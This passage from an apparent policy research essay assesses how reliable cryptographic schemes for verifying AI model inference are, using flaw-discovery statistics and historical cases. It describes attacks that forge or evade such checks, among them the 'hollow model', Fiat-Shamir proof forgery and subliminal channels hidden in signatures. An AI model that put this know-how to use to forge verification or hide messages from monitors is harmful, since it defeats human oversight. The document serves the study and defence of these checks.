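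These flaws matter for AI verification because people build AI provers on the same systems. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) extends Jolt to prove the inference of AI models, and describes a competing system, DeepProve, as based on Ceno. Polyhedra offers a tool that converts ordinary AI models into a form that Expander can prove, and *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* (Shahabi) describes another AI prover that runs on Expander. Three of the six flawed systems are therefore used in AI tools, though this does not mean that those tools' proofs could be forged. Jolt's repair came four months before the *Jolt Atlas* paper, and whether the other tools were exposed depends on which code they reused and when they updated it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal for verifying training also relies on a zkVM.

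AI verification protocols have far less money behind them than zkVMs, but they may not be in worse shape. AI tools that share code with a zkVM benefit from some of its scrutiny, as anyone building on Jolt benefited from OtterSec's work on it. A zkVM also has to handle every instruction a program might contain, which gives its programmers more chances to make mistakes than a prover for one type of model would. But the parts that exist only in the AI tools, such as the handling of a model's layers and approximations, get no such help from the blockchain industry. Their programmers face the same pressure to save time and read the same kind of academic paper. It is hard to see why they would make fewer mistakes, and not as many people are checking their code.

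### Six schemes for checking inference

The six schemes below all try to show that a provider ran the model it said it ran. Two are full cryptographic proofs. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proves a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Jolt Atlas replaces the most awkward calculations with lookups in precomputed tables, and its designers have tested it on GPT-2 and a much smaller model.

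The other four give up some certainty for speed. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using about eight bytes per word fragment, and the verifier recomputes those values. In *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), other members of a network rerun the work, which by the paper's estimate takes about 1 percent of the original effort. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets a verifier check selected layers without its own GPU. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to every internal value of the run, and the verifier checks a few random paths from the output back to the input.

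Few of these have customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold zero-knowledge proofs of inference.

| Scheme | First published | Known users | Attack papers by outsiders | Outside audit or bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | January 2025 | INTELLECT, a distributed training project | None found; a rival has tested it | Not established |
| zkGPT | 2025 | None among four vendors | One, by Gong and colleagues | Not established |
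| VeriLLM | September 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Jolt Atlas | February 2026 | None among four vendors | Not established; OtterSec broke Jolt itself | Not established |
| TensorCommitments | February 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Anchuri and colleagues' path checks | March 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

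"Not established" leaves the answer open. A company may have paid for a private audit, for example, and kept the results to itself.

The one clear outside attack is the hollow model, which applies to zkGPT and to zkLLM, a similar system from 2024, and leaves the soundness of both intact. Gong and colleagues point out that specialists in verifiable computing had known for years that a cheat might satisfy a proof's equations with far less work than they seem to require. As far as they know, nobody had worked out how to do this to a language model, and their attack came about two years after zkLLM was published. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the leading conferences in the field, which is some encouragement for other attackers.

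TOPLOC shows how much depends on who does the testing. Its designers reported that, in the settings they tried, no cheat got past the check and no honest provider failed it. Baser and colleagues then designed attacks tailored to this kind of scheme and claimed that their own method resisted them up to 48 percent better than the best earlier method that needs a GPU on the verifier's side, a description that fits TOPLOC. They were promoting a competitor, so their number deserves some suspicion, but rivals, unlike the original designers, have a motive to look for failures. TOPLOC's designers also raise the possibility that a customer could search for prompts that make an honest provider fail the check, which in a treaty would let one state frame the other.

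Anchuri and colleagues support their scheme with tests that resemble the original case for proof-of-learning. They tried what they call natural strategies for forging a run, and none of them passed the checks. When they substituted one model for a very different one, the checks detected it every time, and from this they infer that the chance of failure is negligible. But if a test has never failed in n independent trials, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about 3/n of the time, because (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 0.05. A thousand clean trials would leave room for a failure rate of 0.3 percent. They would also be weak evidence of how the checks perform against an opponent who has read the paper and is trying to cause a failure.

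Anchuri and colleagues say that they trade soundness for speed, and they recommend their scheme for repeated audits of providers who would face a penalty if caught, which suits a cloud company. VeriLLM also fits its intended setting better than a treaty, because it assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest. Two rival states checking each other can't rely on an honest majority, so even years of scrutiny by blockchain users would not be enough to justify a government's confidence in VeriLLM.

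### Few attacks, or few flaws

An optimist could instead read the table as a sign that these designs may be good, since they and some of their code are public and hardly anyone has published an attack.

This would be persuasive if many people had kept trying to break the schemes, but new designs are arriving much faster than attacks on them. Besides the six in the table, *DiFR* and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* both appeared in November 2025, which makes eight schemes in about fifteen months. The table contains only one outside attack paper, the hollow model. The designers' own tests do not make up for the lack of outside attacks. DiFR's main results, for instance, concern lower-precision number formats, sampling errors and simulated bugs. These are shortcuts and mistakes that occur in ordinary commercial use, and a state that knew how the detector worked would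 choose a different way to cheat.

Outsiders who have looked hard for flaws in these protocols have usually found them. Researchers broke proof-of-learning, the hollow model passed as a large one, and OtterSec broke six proof systems with one idea. We hear about these searches because they succeeded, so they don't show that nearly every design in this area is broken. The flaw rate would be half if OtterSec looked at 12 systems to find its six, but only a tenth if it looked at 60, and we can't tell from its account which is closer. Even a tenth would be an uncomfortable rate for a state about to sign a treaty, especially since it covers only one class of error.

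The better defence of these schemes is that they are too young to judge. TOPLOC is less than two years old, and Anchuri and colleagues' scheme is nine months old. Problems in other designs have taken very different lengths of time to emerge. Outsiders contradicted proof-of-learning's security claim in the year it appeared, the hollow model appeared about two years after zkLLM, and SIKE lasted eleven years. A scheme that has survived for 18 months may have an undiscovered flaw, or it may be sound.

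This defence is fair to the designers, who have not been shown to have done anything wrong, but it does not help anyone who wants to rely on their work soon, because the designs are still too new to trust. Age alone does not make a protocol trustworthy either. Proof-of-learning is five years old, and its central difficulty is still unresolved. Designers also keep changing their protocols, often for good reasons. Benno and colleagues replaced Jolt's method of committing to data with one that suits smaller proofs, so part of whatever scrutiny Jolt has had does not carry over to the AI version. The relevant measure is how many hours competent people have spent attacking the version a state would use, and nobody has published that number for most of these schemes.

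## Estimating how long a flaw stays hidden

Even if designers published how many hours competent people had spent attacking their protocols, a state would still have to use that figure to estimate the chance of a hidden flaw and how soon someone would find it. Probability theory has formulas for both, but nobody can yet measure the inputs for an AI verification protocol. The worked examples therefore use invented values, but they show which inputs matter most.

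### A known detection rate

If a protocol has exactly one flaw, the expected time to discover it is 1/(hE) years. Here h is the detection rate, the chance that one expert-hour (an hour of competent attack work) uncovers the flaw, and E is the number of expert-hours people spend on the protocol each year. This assumes that every hour has the same small chance of success, so the flaw stays hidden after x expert-hours with probability e^(−hx). If h is one in 1,000, the expected time is ten years for a protocol that gets 100 expert-hours a year and six months for one that gets 2,000.

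Designers can shorten the time a flaw stays hidden by raising h as well as E. Clear documentation and working test code spare an attacker much of the reading and reverse-engineering that Albrecht and Paterson describe. If that halves the hours an attack takes, it helps as much as doubling the number of attackers.

### An unknown detection rate

In practice nobody knows h. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) notes that some flaws in well-known open-source software stay hidden for decades, while people find others as soon as the product comes out. A standard way to express this uncertainty is to give h a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. Roughly, this is the belief of someone who has seen attackers find similar flaws a times in b hours of work. The average detection rate is a/b, and a small a means the true rate could be far from that average.

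Averaging e^(−hx) over this distribution gives the chance that a flaw survives x expert-hours:

S = (b/(b+x))^a

The formula comes from reliability engineering. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used it to examine how much confidence in a program a long test without failures justifies. After x hours without a discovery, the belief about h is still a gamma distribution, with b + x in place of b. The expected further effort is then (b+x)/(a−1) hours if a is greater than 1. If a is 1 or less, extremely well-hidden flaws are likely enough to make the expected effort infinite.

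The protocol may also have no flaw. The earlier formula for a review that finds nothing applies here, with 1 − S as the chance that reviewers would find a flaw if there were one. If the chance of a flaw starts at p, it becomes pS/(pS + 1 − p) after x hours of review that find nothing. For example, let p = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1,000.

| Expert-hours without a break | Chance of a flaw | Expected further hours, if there is a flaw | At 100 hours a year | At 2,000 hours a year |
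|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,000 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 500 | 31% | 1,500 | 15 years | 9 months |
| 2,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 30 years | 18 months |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 11,000 | 110 years | 5.5 years |

A flaw would survive the first 500 hours with probability (1,000/1,500)^2, or 0.44, so finding nothing in that time only lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 to 31 percent. The expected further effort to find a flaw rises as the hours accumulate, because attackers would probably have found an easy flaw by then and any that remains is likely to be hard to find.

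The averages also overstate how long a typical flaw stays hidden. After 500 hours without finding a flaw, attackers have an even chance of finding a remaining one within about 620 more hours, but a few flaws that are very hard to find raise the average to 1,500.

Uncertainty about h matters more as clean hours accumulate. If we knew that h was exactly one in 500, the average in this example, 10,000 clean hours would cut the chance of a flaw to about one in 500 million. The result also depends on the shape of the distribution for h. With a = 1 and b = 500, the average detection rate is the same, and the chance of a flaw after 500 clean hours is 33 percent instead of 31 percent. After 10,000 hours it is 4.5 percent, more than five times the figure in the table. We therefore cannot tell from a protocol's early record which shape is right, although the shape largely determines how much a long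 clean record lowers the chance of a flaw.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similarly discouraging result. An observer with no useful prior knowledge who sees a program run for some period without failing can give it only an even chance of running as long again. They also found that an engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours without failure can give it an even chance of running for a million more only by believing almost that much before the test began.

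Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, avoid choosing a and b. They start with a probability that the software has no faults and look for the least favourable distribution of failure rates. If that probability is 0.5, software that has run for some period without failing has at least an 80 percent chance of running equally long again without failing. In the worked example, the figure is 87 percent after 500 hours. But they warn against using this worst case to bound the chance that the software is fault-free. If a flaw may be arbitrarily hard to find, hours without failure need not reduce the chance that it exists.

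The guarantee also weakens when the future period is much longer than the past one, which is a problem if a rival state spends more hours looking for flaws than the public did. Suppose the public finds no flaw in 500 hours of work on the protocol from the worked example, and a state then spends 3,000 hours on it. The state has a 27 percent chance of finding a flaw.

### The race with a secret finder

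A public finder discloses a flaw, and a secret finder, such as a state planning to cheat, keeps it for use. If neither has found the flaw yet and both have the same detection rate, the public finder gets there first with probability

E_public / (E_public + E_secret)

The detection rate h cancels out, so the public finder's chance of finding the flaw first depends only on its share of the total hours. If the secret finder spends 3,000 hours a year, the public finder is first about 3 percent of the time with 100 hours a year and 40 percent with 2,000. To be first 90 percent of the time, the public finder would need 27,000 hours a year.

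Three thousand hours is only about two people working full time, and a large intelligence agency could easily assign 20. With 2,000 public hours, the chance that public researchers find the flaw first would then be about 6 percent. Greater skill has the same effect as more people. If the original two people find flaws three times as fast per hour as the public researchers do, the public researchers' chance falls from 40 percent to 18 percent. The formula also leaves out any head start. If the state spends 3,000 hours on the protocol in the worked example before anyone else looks, it has a 94 percent chance of finding an existing flaw.

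However, public work is valuable even when the state finds a flaw first, because it limits how long the state can cheat. In the worked example after 500 clean hours, the public then needs another 15 years on average to find the flaw at 100 hours a year, but only nine months at 2,000. Nine months may still be long enough for a secret training run, but the flaw is much less attractive to a state that wants to cheat for a decade. For ordinary software, *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) cites a RAND finding that flaws known only to the hackers who can exploit them typically go undetected for five years.

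If making a protocol easier to study helps outside researchers and a rival state equally, it doesn't change who is likely to find a flaw first. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson similarly argues that publishing source code helps attackers and defenders equally in an ideal case. Faster discovery on both sides does, however, shorten the period in which a state can use a flaw. In a treaty, the rival state has the protocol's documents anyway, so withholding them from the public would slow down only the outside researchers.

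### What the history of software flaws shows

Anderson's argument relies on a model in which each software bug escapes t hours of random testing with probability e^(−rt), where r differs from bug to bug. Testing removes the easy bugs early and leaves the hard ones. Over a wide range of t, the program's failure rate therefore falls roughly as K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so ten times as much testing makes the program only about ten times as reliable.

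The gamma model has the same slow decline. If a flaw is still hidden after x hours, its average detection rate is a/(b+x), which in the worked example falls from one per 500 hours at the start to one per 5,500 hours after 10,000 hours. The decline comes from not knowing how difficult a single flaw is to find, whereas Anderson's comes from having many bugs of different difficulty.

In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command-and-control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

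Security flaws seem to follow a similar pattern, although researchers have disagreed about it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods, which would mean that searching and patching had done little to reduce the number left. Ozment and Schechter objected in *Milk or Wine* that the database he used did not reliably record when each flaw first appeared. They traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, back through its source code.

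Of these, 87 were already present when the study period began in 1998. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven and a half years to 28 in the second. Half of the old flaws that were found took more than 2.6 years to find, and since others were presumably still hidden, the true median is longer. Exponential models, which would suit flaws that are all equally hard to find, did not fit the data. Musa's logarithmic model was the only one of seven that did. Its discovery rate eventually falls roughly as 1/t, like Anderson's, and it implied that about a third of the old flaws remained undiscovered at the end of the period.

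In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 263 OpenBSD flaws over 22 years and 1,630 Firefox flaws over nine. The median time from the release of the flawed code to the release of a fix was 477 days for OpenBSD and 308 for Firefox. Both are much shorter than Ozment and Schechter's figure, partly because Shi and colleagues dated each flaw from the newest line its fix changed. But a tenth of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than 7.3 years.

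Their percentiles allow a rough check on the gamma model, because the ratio of two percentiles depends on a but not on b.

| | 75th percentile ÷ median | 90th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| Same detection rate for every flaw | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Gamma distribution with a = 2 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| OpenBSD | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Firefox | 2.4 | 5.0 |

The match with a = 2 is surprisingly close, while assuming a single detection rate gives a poor match. This is weak evidence that the invented shape in the worked example is not absurd. It is weak because the lifetimes are in days, which can stand in for expert-hours only if effort is steady, and because the data leave out flaws that nobody has found.

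The assumption of steady search effort is doubtful. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. The fall from 58 reports to 28 could mean that flaws had become scarcer or fewer people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the Mozilla project the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This correlation doesn't show which one drove the other, but it makes the count of fixes a risky measure of how many flaws are left.

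### From programs to cryptographic designs

These studies apply best to the software that implements a protocol. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* summarises a study of 11 open-source projects in which flaws lasted about four years on average before they were found and fixed. The average was about two years in Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A missing hash input like the one OtterSec found is a programming mistake, so OpenSSL is a reasonable comparison. If anything, flaws in OpenSSL should be found sooner, since it has far more users than any AI verification protocol.

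Users help expose security flaws by stumbling on bugs. When a browser crashes, a user may report it, and a developer may then find a security flaw behind the crash. Users of a verifier that accepts false proofs have nothing to report, so a protocol's flaws may stay hidden longer than a browser's even with the same number of experts looking for them.

We can learn much less from the data about flaws in a design. Anderson's argument depends on there being "enough bugs for statistical arguments to work", which is a reasonable assumption for an operating system with millions of lines of code, but a cryptographic design may have one serious flaw or none. Nobody can fit a curve to a single discovery, so for a design the gamma distribution describes someone's belief rather than an observed frequency.

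Reliability engineers also have a different idea of which faults are harmless. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A telephone company can tolerate such a fault because the combination of events that triggers it almost never occurs by chance, but a dishonest prover would look for that combination and produce it on purpose.

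By relying on calendar time, researchers may also have misjudged how quickly a flaw stops being dangerous. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, distinguishes the time until someone notices a flaw from the time during which an attacker can exploit it. The second period lasts until users install the fix, which many are slow to do. Two rival governments may be slower still if they have to agree on a new version of the protocol before either can install it.

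### Where the model fails

The formulas count every expert-hour as a fresh attempt, but teams that don't publish their failures repeat one another's work. If half of the 10,000 hours in the worked example went into ideas that others had already tried, only 5,000 would count, and the chance of a flaw would be 2.7 percent instead of 0.8 percent. Anderson describes an experience familiar to software testers, in which one person tests a program until it seems very reliable and a second person then quickly finds several new bugs. A hundred hours from someone with a different background may be worth more than another thousand from the same team.

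Some attackers will never find a particular flaw, however long they look. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models four methods of finding software flaws. In the model, the simplest method, which feeds a program randomly altered inputs without looking inside it, stops finding new flaws after a few months, while the other three are still finding them after ten years. Similarly, a cryptographer who knows nothing about transformers could study the equations behind a proof of inference for years without thinking of the hollow model.

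This changes the worked example. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the flaw, if it exists, is one that none of the experts looking for it could find. After they have searched for 10,000 hours and found nothing, the chance that there is a flaw is about 17 percent instead of 0.8 percent, and more work by the same kind of experts will hardly reduce it. A state with a broader range of experts may be able to find the flaw. Before relying on a large number of expert-hours, a government should therefore ask which kinds of attack those experts could have found.

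A new technique can also raise the detection rate suddenly, as happened with SIKE. Attack-finding AI models could produce similar jumps for many designs at once. If a technique makes both the public and secret finders ten times as fast, each one's chance of finding the flaw first stays the same, and the expected nine months in the earlier example shrink to less than one. If only the secret finder gets it, the public finder's chance of being first, with 2,000 hours a year against 3,000, drops from 40 percent to about 6 percent. A clean record from before the new technique is little evidence against flaws that the older methods could not find.

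The discussion so far has assumed at most one flaw. If there are several, the public finder has to find every one of them before the secret finder does. With three independent flaws and a 40 percent chance of finding each one first, the public finder has about a 6 percent chance of finding all three first. Anderson gives an extreme case, a system with a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who works for a million hours has only about one chance in 1,000 of having found that same bug.

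It is also easy to conclude too early that no flaws remain. Jelinski and Moranda's early model of software reliability assumed that a program starts with a fixed number of faults and that removing each one improves reliability by the same amount. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, applied it to the failure records of real programs. For one program, the model fitted in the usual way implied from the 25th failure onwards that no faults remained, but the program kept failing. Littlewood and Sofer got better predictions by putting gamma distributions on the model's unknown quantities.

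Discoveries of flaws aren't independent either. In a separate paper, Ozment calls most work on vulnerability discovery models theoretically unsound, particularly because the models assume that discoveries are independent. Once OtterSec knew what kind of mistake to look for, it found the same one in six proof systems. A model that treated these as six independent discoveries would badly overestimate how quickly OtterSec's researchers could find a new kind of flaw. Publishing one flaw can also help the public by showing everyone where to look for others.

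### Why nobody can measure the inputs yet

Estimating h for AI verification protocols requires knowing how many hours people spent attacking them, including hours that found nothing, but those figures are unpublished. The known discoveries have only dates, so we can't tell whether the hollow model took longer to appear than the first attack on proof-of-learning because it was harder to find or because fewer people were looking. Bounty claims for Poseidon, a hash function for zero-knowledge proofs, are also dated but don't show the hours worked.

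The shape parameter a is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how widely detection rates vary from flaw to flaw. Shi and colleagues had nearly 1,900 flaws to work with, while AI verification has a handful from very different systems. Pooling them with flaws in ciphers or zkVMs would help only if those flaws are equally hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini looked for a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are and concluded that none existed.

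The starting chance of a flaw, p, has the same problem. Suppose ten earlier protocols, built by the same methods, had all turned out to be sound. For an observer who starts out ignorant, the standard formula (n+1)/(n+2) gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being sound, or about an 8 percent chance of a flaw. Nobody can point to ten such protocols, because surviving for a few years does not show that a protocol is sound. Formal proofs should lower p, but it is hard to say by how much. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

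A government has little reason to trust experts' guesses about how long a flaw will stay hidden. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A cryptographer may wait eleven years to learn that a design was always broken, and will see few such cases in a career.

States don't disclose how much effort they put into secretly looking for flaws, but a government can estimate what its own agencies could do and assume that its rival is about as capable.

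Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Detailed reports of failed attacks would supply some of the missing figures for hours spent. A designer could also plant flaws in copies of a protocol and time how long reviewers take to find them. If reviewers found seven out of ten planted flaws in 500 hours, that would directly measure how well they detect that kind of flaw. It would not measure how well they detect flaws the designer had never thought of, which are the ones treaty parties most need outsiders to find.

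## Hiring experts to examine a protocol

The most direct way to get outsiders to look for such flaws is to pay them. Hiring examiners avoids the problem that cryptanalysts pick their own targets, and it leaves a record of who looked and for how long. But the client chooses the examiners and decides which documents and code they see and when they have to stop. It may also decide whether anyone else reads their report and whether a bad result changes anything.

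### Swiss electronic voting

Online voting in Switzerland is a close civilian analogue of an AI verification protocol. The election authorities are the prover, and they have to convince everyone else that they counted the votes correctly without revealing how anyone voted. Swiss Post, the national postal service, worked with the technology company Scytl on a new system in which outsiders could check the whole count.

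The federal government and the cantons first ordered a public intrusion test, which ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. Swiss Post published the source code beforehand. Participants could earn between 100 and 50,000 francs for a finding, up to 150,000 in total, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Öffentlicher Intrusionstest 2019* (2019). The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test for e-voting to take place in February and March* puts the public contribution at 250,000 francs. Of this, 150,000 went towards Swiss Post's costs and 100,000 to SCRT, a security company that registered participants and evaluated their reports. Swiss Post decided how much to pay for each finding.

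More than 3,000 people took part. They submitted 173 findings, and Swiss Post and the authorities confirmed 16, all in the lowest category. Nobody broke into the system or changed a vote. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* gives 100 francs as the reward for "uncritical optimization possibilities". If all 16 findings earned that minimum, the rewards totalled 1,600 francs.

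Volunteers who read the code did much better. On 12 March, just over two weeks into the test, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that an authority could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification. In the Swiss system, a series of servers shuffles and re-encrypts the votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server must then prove that the votes coming out are the ones that went in. The proof uses commitments, which are supposed to stop the server from changing its numbers later.

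In a simplified commitment scheme, the server commits to a number m by picking a random number r and publishing g^m × h^r, where g and h are public constants. This binds the server only if it doesn't know how h relates to g. Suppose it knows that h = g^5. The published value is then g^(m+5r), so m = 1 with r = 7 gives the same value as m = 6 with r = 6, namely g^36, and the server can claim to have committed to either number. Cryptographers call such secret knowledge a trapdoor, and the Swiss code allowed an authority to have one.

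The same three researchers then found that an authority could also forge the proof of correct decryption, because of a mistake in the Fiat–Shamir step, where OtterSec later found many others. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes failures in both checks that Swiss rules required, the voter's check on their own vote and the public's check on the count.

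The prize money doesn't seem to explain who found the flaw, since participants in the test could study the code too. Haines and another researcher, Haenni, each found the trapdoor independently of Lewis, Pereira and Teague, so it was probably easy to find for someone who knew how shuffle proofs work. Most of the 3,000 participants presumably didn't know this, and another month of testing would have made little difference.

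Swiss Post acknowledged a critical error and had Scytl correct it, but pointed out that the error did not let anyone infiltrate the system. An operator who wants to cheat doesn't need to infiltrate its own system, and neither does a state that runs the data centre under inspection. A treaty partner needs to know whether the protocol constrains insiders, but an intrusion test mostly measures how well a system keeps outsiders out.

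Swiss Post then suspended its system. The Federal Chancellery authorised the six cantons using Geneva's rival system to offer online voting on 19 May and promised a review.

Under the later arrangements, the federal government commissions its own examiners, and Swiss Post also offers a standing bounty. The examiners have included Haines, Pereira and Teague, who had all found flaws in 2019 without being hired to look. In *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System* (2022), they found the documentation much clearer than before and wrote that the added clarity had exposed many existing issues. They still found significant gaps in the specifications of the protocol and of its verification, and wrote that, for the moment, the review was lengthening the list of open questions.

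Five months later, about 3,400 hackers took part in another intrusion test, and Swiss Post counted 60,000 attacks, none of them successful. A government that saw only those figures would have had a much more favorable view of the system than one that had also read the examiners' report. In its Q&A *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, the Federal Chancellery denied that such a test is meant to prove that e-voting cannot be hacked.

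Participation figures are also a poor measure of effort. Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (2024) reports activity from 6,923 IP addresses between 17 June and 3 July. But Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024) shows that only 146 addresses made more than 50 attempts, and a script can make 50 attempts in seconds. The participants submitted four findings. Swiss Post confirmed one, a minor one about how its servers communicate, and paid 1,500 francs for it plus a bonus of 3,000 for the first confirmed report. Neither page says how many hours experts spent on the test.

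### A hidden message in a missile count

The Swiss flaws would have let the prover cheat. In an earlier arms control case, the verifier could have cheated, and the experts who reviewed the protocol apparently missed this possibility.

In 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* puts the number of missiles at 100 and explains that giant trucks would move them around at random, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos to succeed. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether a missile was there and sign the report so that the Americans could not forge it. The report would pass through an American monitoring station and was supposed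 to contain only whether the silo held a missile.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, noticed that the signature could carry a message of its own. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest case. The host of the sensor holds a decryption key and checks that each encrypted report decrypts to the expected text. But the sensor has two encryption keys, which turn the same text into two different encrypted versions that both decrypt correctly. It uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host sees the expected text either way, while the receiver, who knows both keys, works out which one the sensor used and so learns an extra bit.

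Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024. Even at one hidden bit per report, a sensor could reveal its location in ten reports. Knowing the locations, the Soviet Union would have needed to hit 100 silos instead of 1,000. Some later signature schemes can hide bits without a second key. They put a random number into each signature, so the signer can try new numbers until the signature contains the right bits. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues estimate in *The Newton Channel* that hiding ten bits this way takes about a thousand tries, which is trivial for a computer.

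Simmons was not one of the protocol's appointed reviewers. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells his longer account, in which all the experts had approved the protocol before it reached Sandia. Sandia was helping with the hardware and had no role in the cryptography, but Simmons saw the problem immediately. The NSA, which had worked on the scheme, accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The Americans never used the protocol, and Simmons attributed this to cost.

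Parts of this history are uncertain. Simmons wrote the longer account about 20 years after the event, using some notes he no longer understood. One reader of the blog doubts that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles, and the blog's author knew of no other source. The core of the story is better supported, because Simmons had already written in the 1985 paper that he first conceived of the hidden channel as a way to cheat in treaty verification.

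The reviewers had presumably concentrated on whether anyone could forge a report, since the signature was meant to prevent forgery. Simmons looked at what else the signature could do. An AI treaty might well use the same arrangement, with one state's devices signing reports from inside another state's data centre, close to the model weights that the host most wants to protect. Examiners of that protocol would have to look for leaks as well as false claims. In this case the repair is easy once somebody has noticed the problem. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature scheme with no random number, which leaves the signer nothing to choose.

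### Three days on MinRoot

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, designed MinRoot as a verifiable delay function. Such a function takes a known, long time to compute, even with an enormous number of processors, but anyone can check the result quickly. The Foundation wanted one to generate shared random numbers that participants could not bias. It had already moved away from an earlier RSA-based design after the company ZenGo, during an audit, found an attack on the planned setup procedure.

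*MinRoot* (Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari, 2022) proposed the new function, suggested weakened versions for public scrutiny and announced bounties for certain kinds of cryptanalysis. The Foundation then invited researchers to a meeting from 28 to 30 April 2023 to examine it. *Analysis of MinRoot* (Leurent, Mennink and colleagues, 2023) names 20 authors and collaborators from outside the Foundation, including Heninger, Canteaut and Vincent Rijmen, one of the two designers of AES. Three of them had done some preliminary analysis. At the meeting, two groups looked for attacks and a third worked on the theory.

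MinRoot repeats a simple step about 2^40 times, each time taking a fifth root modulo a prime of about 254 bits. On a purpose-built chip, one step takes about 230 nanoseconds, so the whole computation takes nearly three days. The designers claimed that an attacker with up to 2^128 processors could not cut that time by more than half.

The larger attack group found a faster way to compute fifth roots. The fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots, so an attacker can prepare a table of roots for small primes. To find the root of a large number, the attacker uses many processors to try different multiples of it until one has only small prime factors, then looks up their roots and multiplies them. One version of the attack would be 20 times as fast as the standard method, reducing three days to about three and a half hours. It would need 2^29 (about 540 million) processors, and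 the estimate leaves out the time they would spend communicating.

Leurent and colleagues doubted whether anyone could build such a machine, but some of their results clearly broke MinRoot's security claim. They also disproved the claim's underlying assumption that extra processors cannot speed up calculating a root. Two older delay functions, Sloth++ (2018) and VeeDo (2020), had relied on the same assumption.

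The Foundation's cryptography team accepted the result. In *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues advised against using any delay function in Ethereum for the time being. They explained that people had judged MinRoot secure against the attacks that work on hash functions and ciphers, which turned out to be the wrong attacks to worry about. AI verification may be in a similar position, since it also lacks a set of known attacks to try on each new design.

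A commenter on the statement wrote that Bernstein had argued at least four years earlier that parallel arithmetic would speed up every delay function. If so, part of the warning had been public for years, but the people responsible for these designs could ignore it far more easily than a report the Foundation had asked for.

The examiners also got academic credit. The attack became a paper at CRYPTO 2024, according to the University of Luxembourg, where one of them works. It may therefore be easier to build a career on examining clean mathematical designs by invitation than on the kind of work that Albrecht and Paterson do.

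### What the money buys

| Examination | Cost to the client | First serious finding | Who chose the examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intrusion test, 2019 | At least 250,000 francs | None in four weeks | Open to anyone |
| Volunteers reading the Swiss code, 2019 | Nothing | Published 15 days after the test opened | Themselves |
| Missile protocol, 1978 | Part of one employee's time | Immediately, by Simmons's account | Nobody chose Simmons |
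| MinRoot, 2023 | Not stated | Within three days, after preliminary work | Ethereum Foundation |

These cases suggest that the right specialist matters far more than the budget. They also make hiring experts look more reliable than it is. Experts examined the missile protocol too and approved it, and we know they missed a flaw only because Simmons later found it.

A meeting like the one on MinRoot is affordable. At invented rates of $2,000 a day and $2,000 for travel, 20 outside researchers would cost $160,000 for three days, about 4 percent of the $4.1 million in grants that Baker and colleagues found for 2024. If they all worked eight hours a day, they would put in 480 expert-hours, which a protocol that attracts 100 hours a year would take almost five years to accumulate. In the worked example from the previous section, 480 hours give a 54 percent chance of finding a flaw if there is one.

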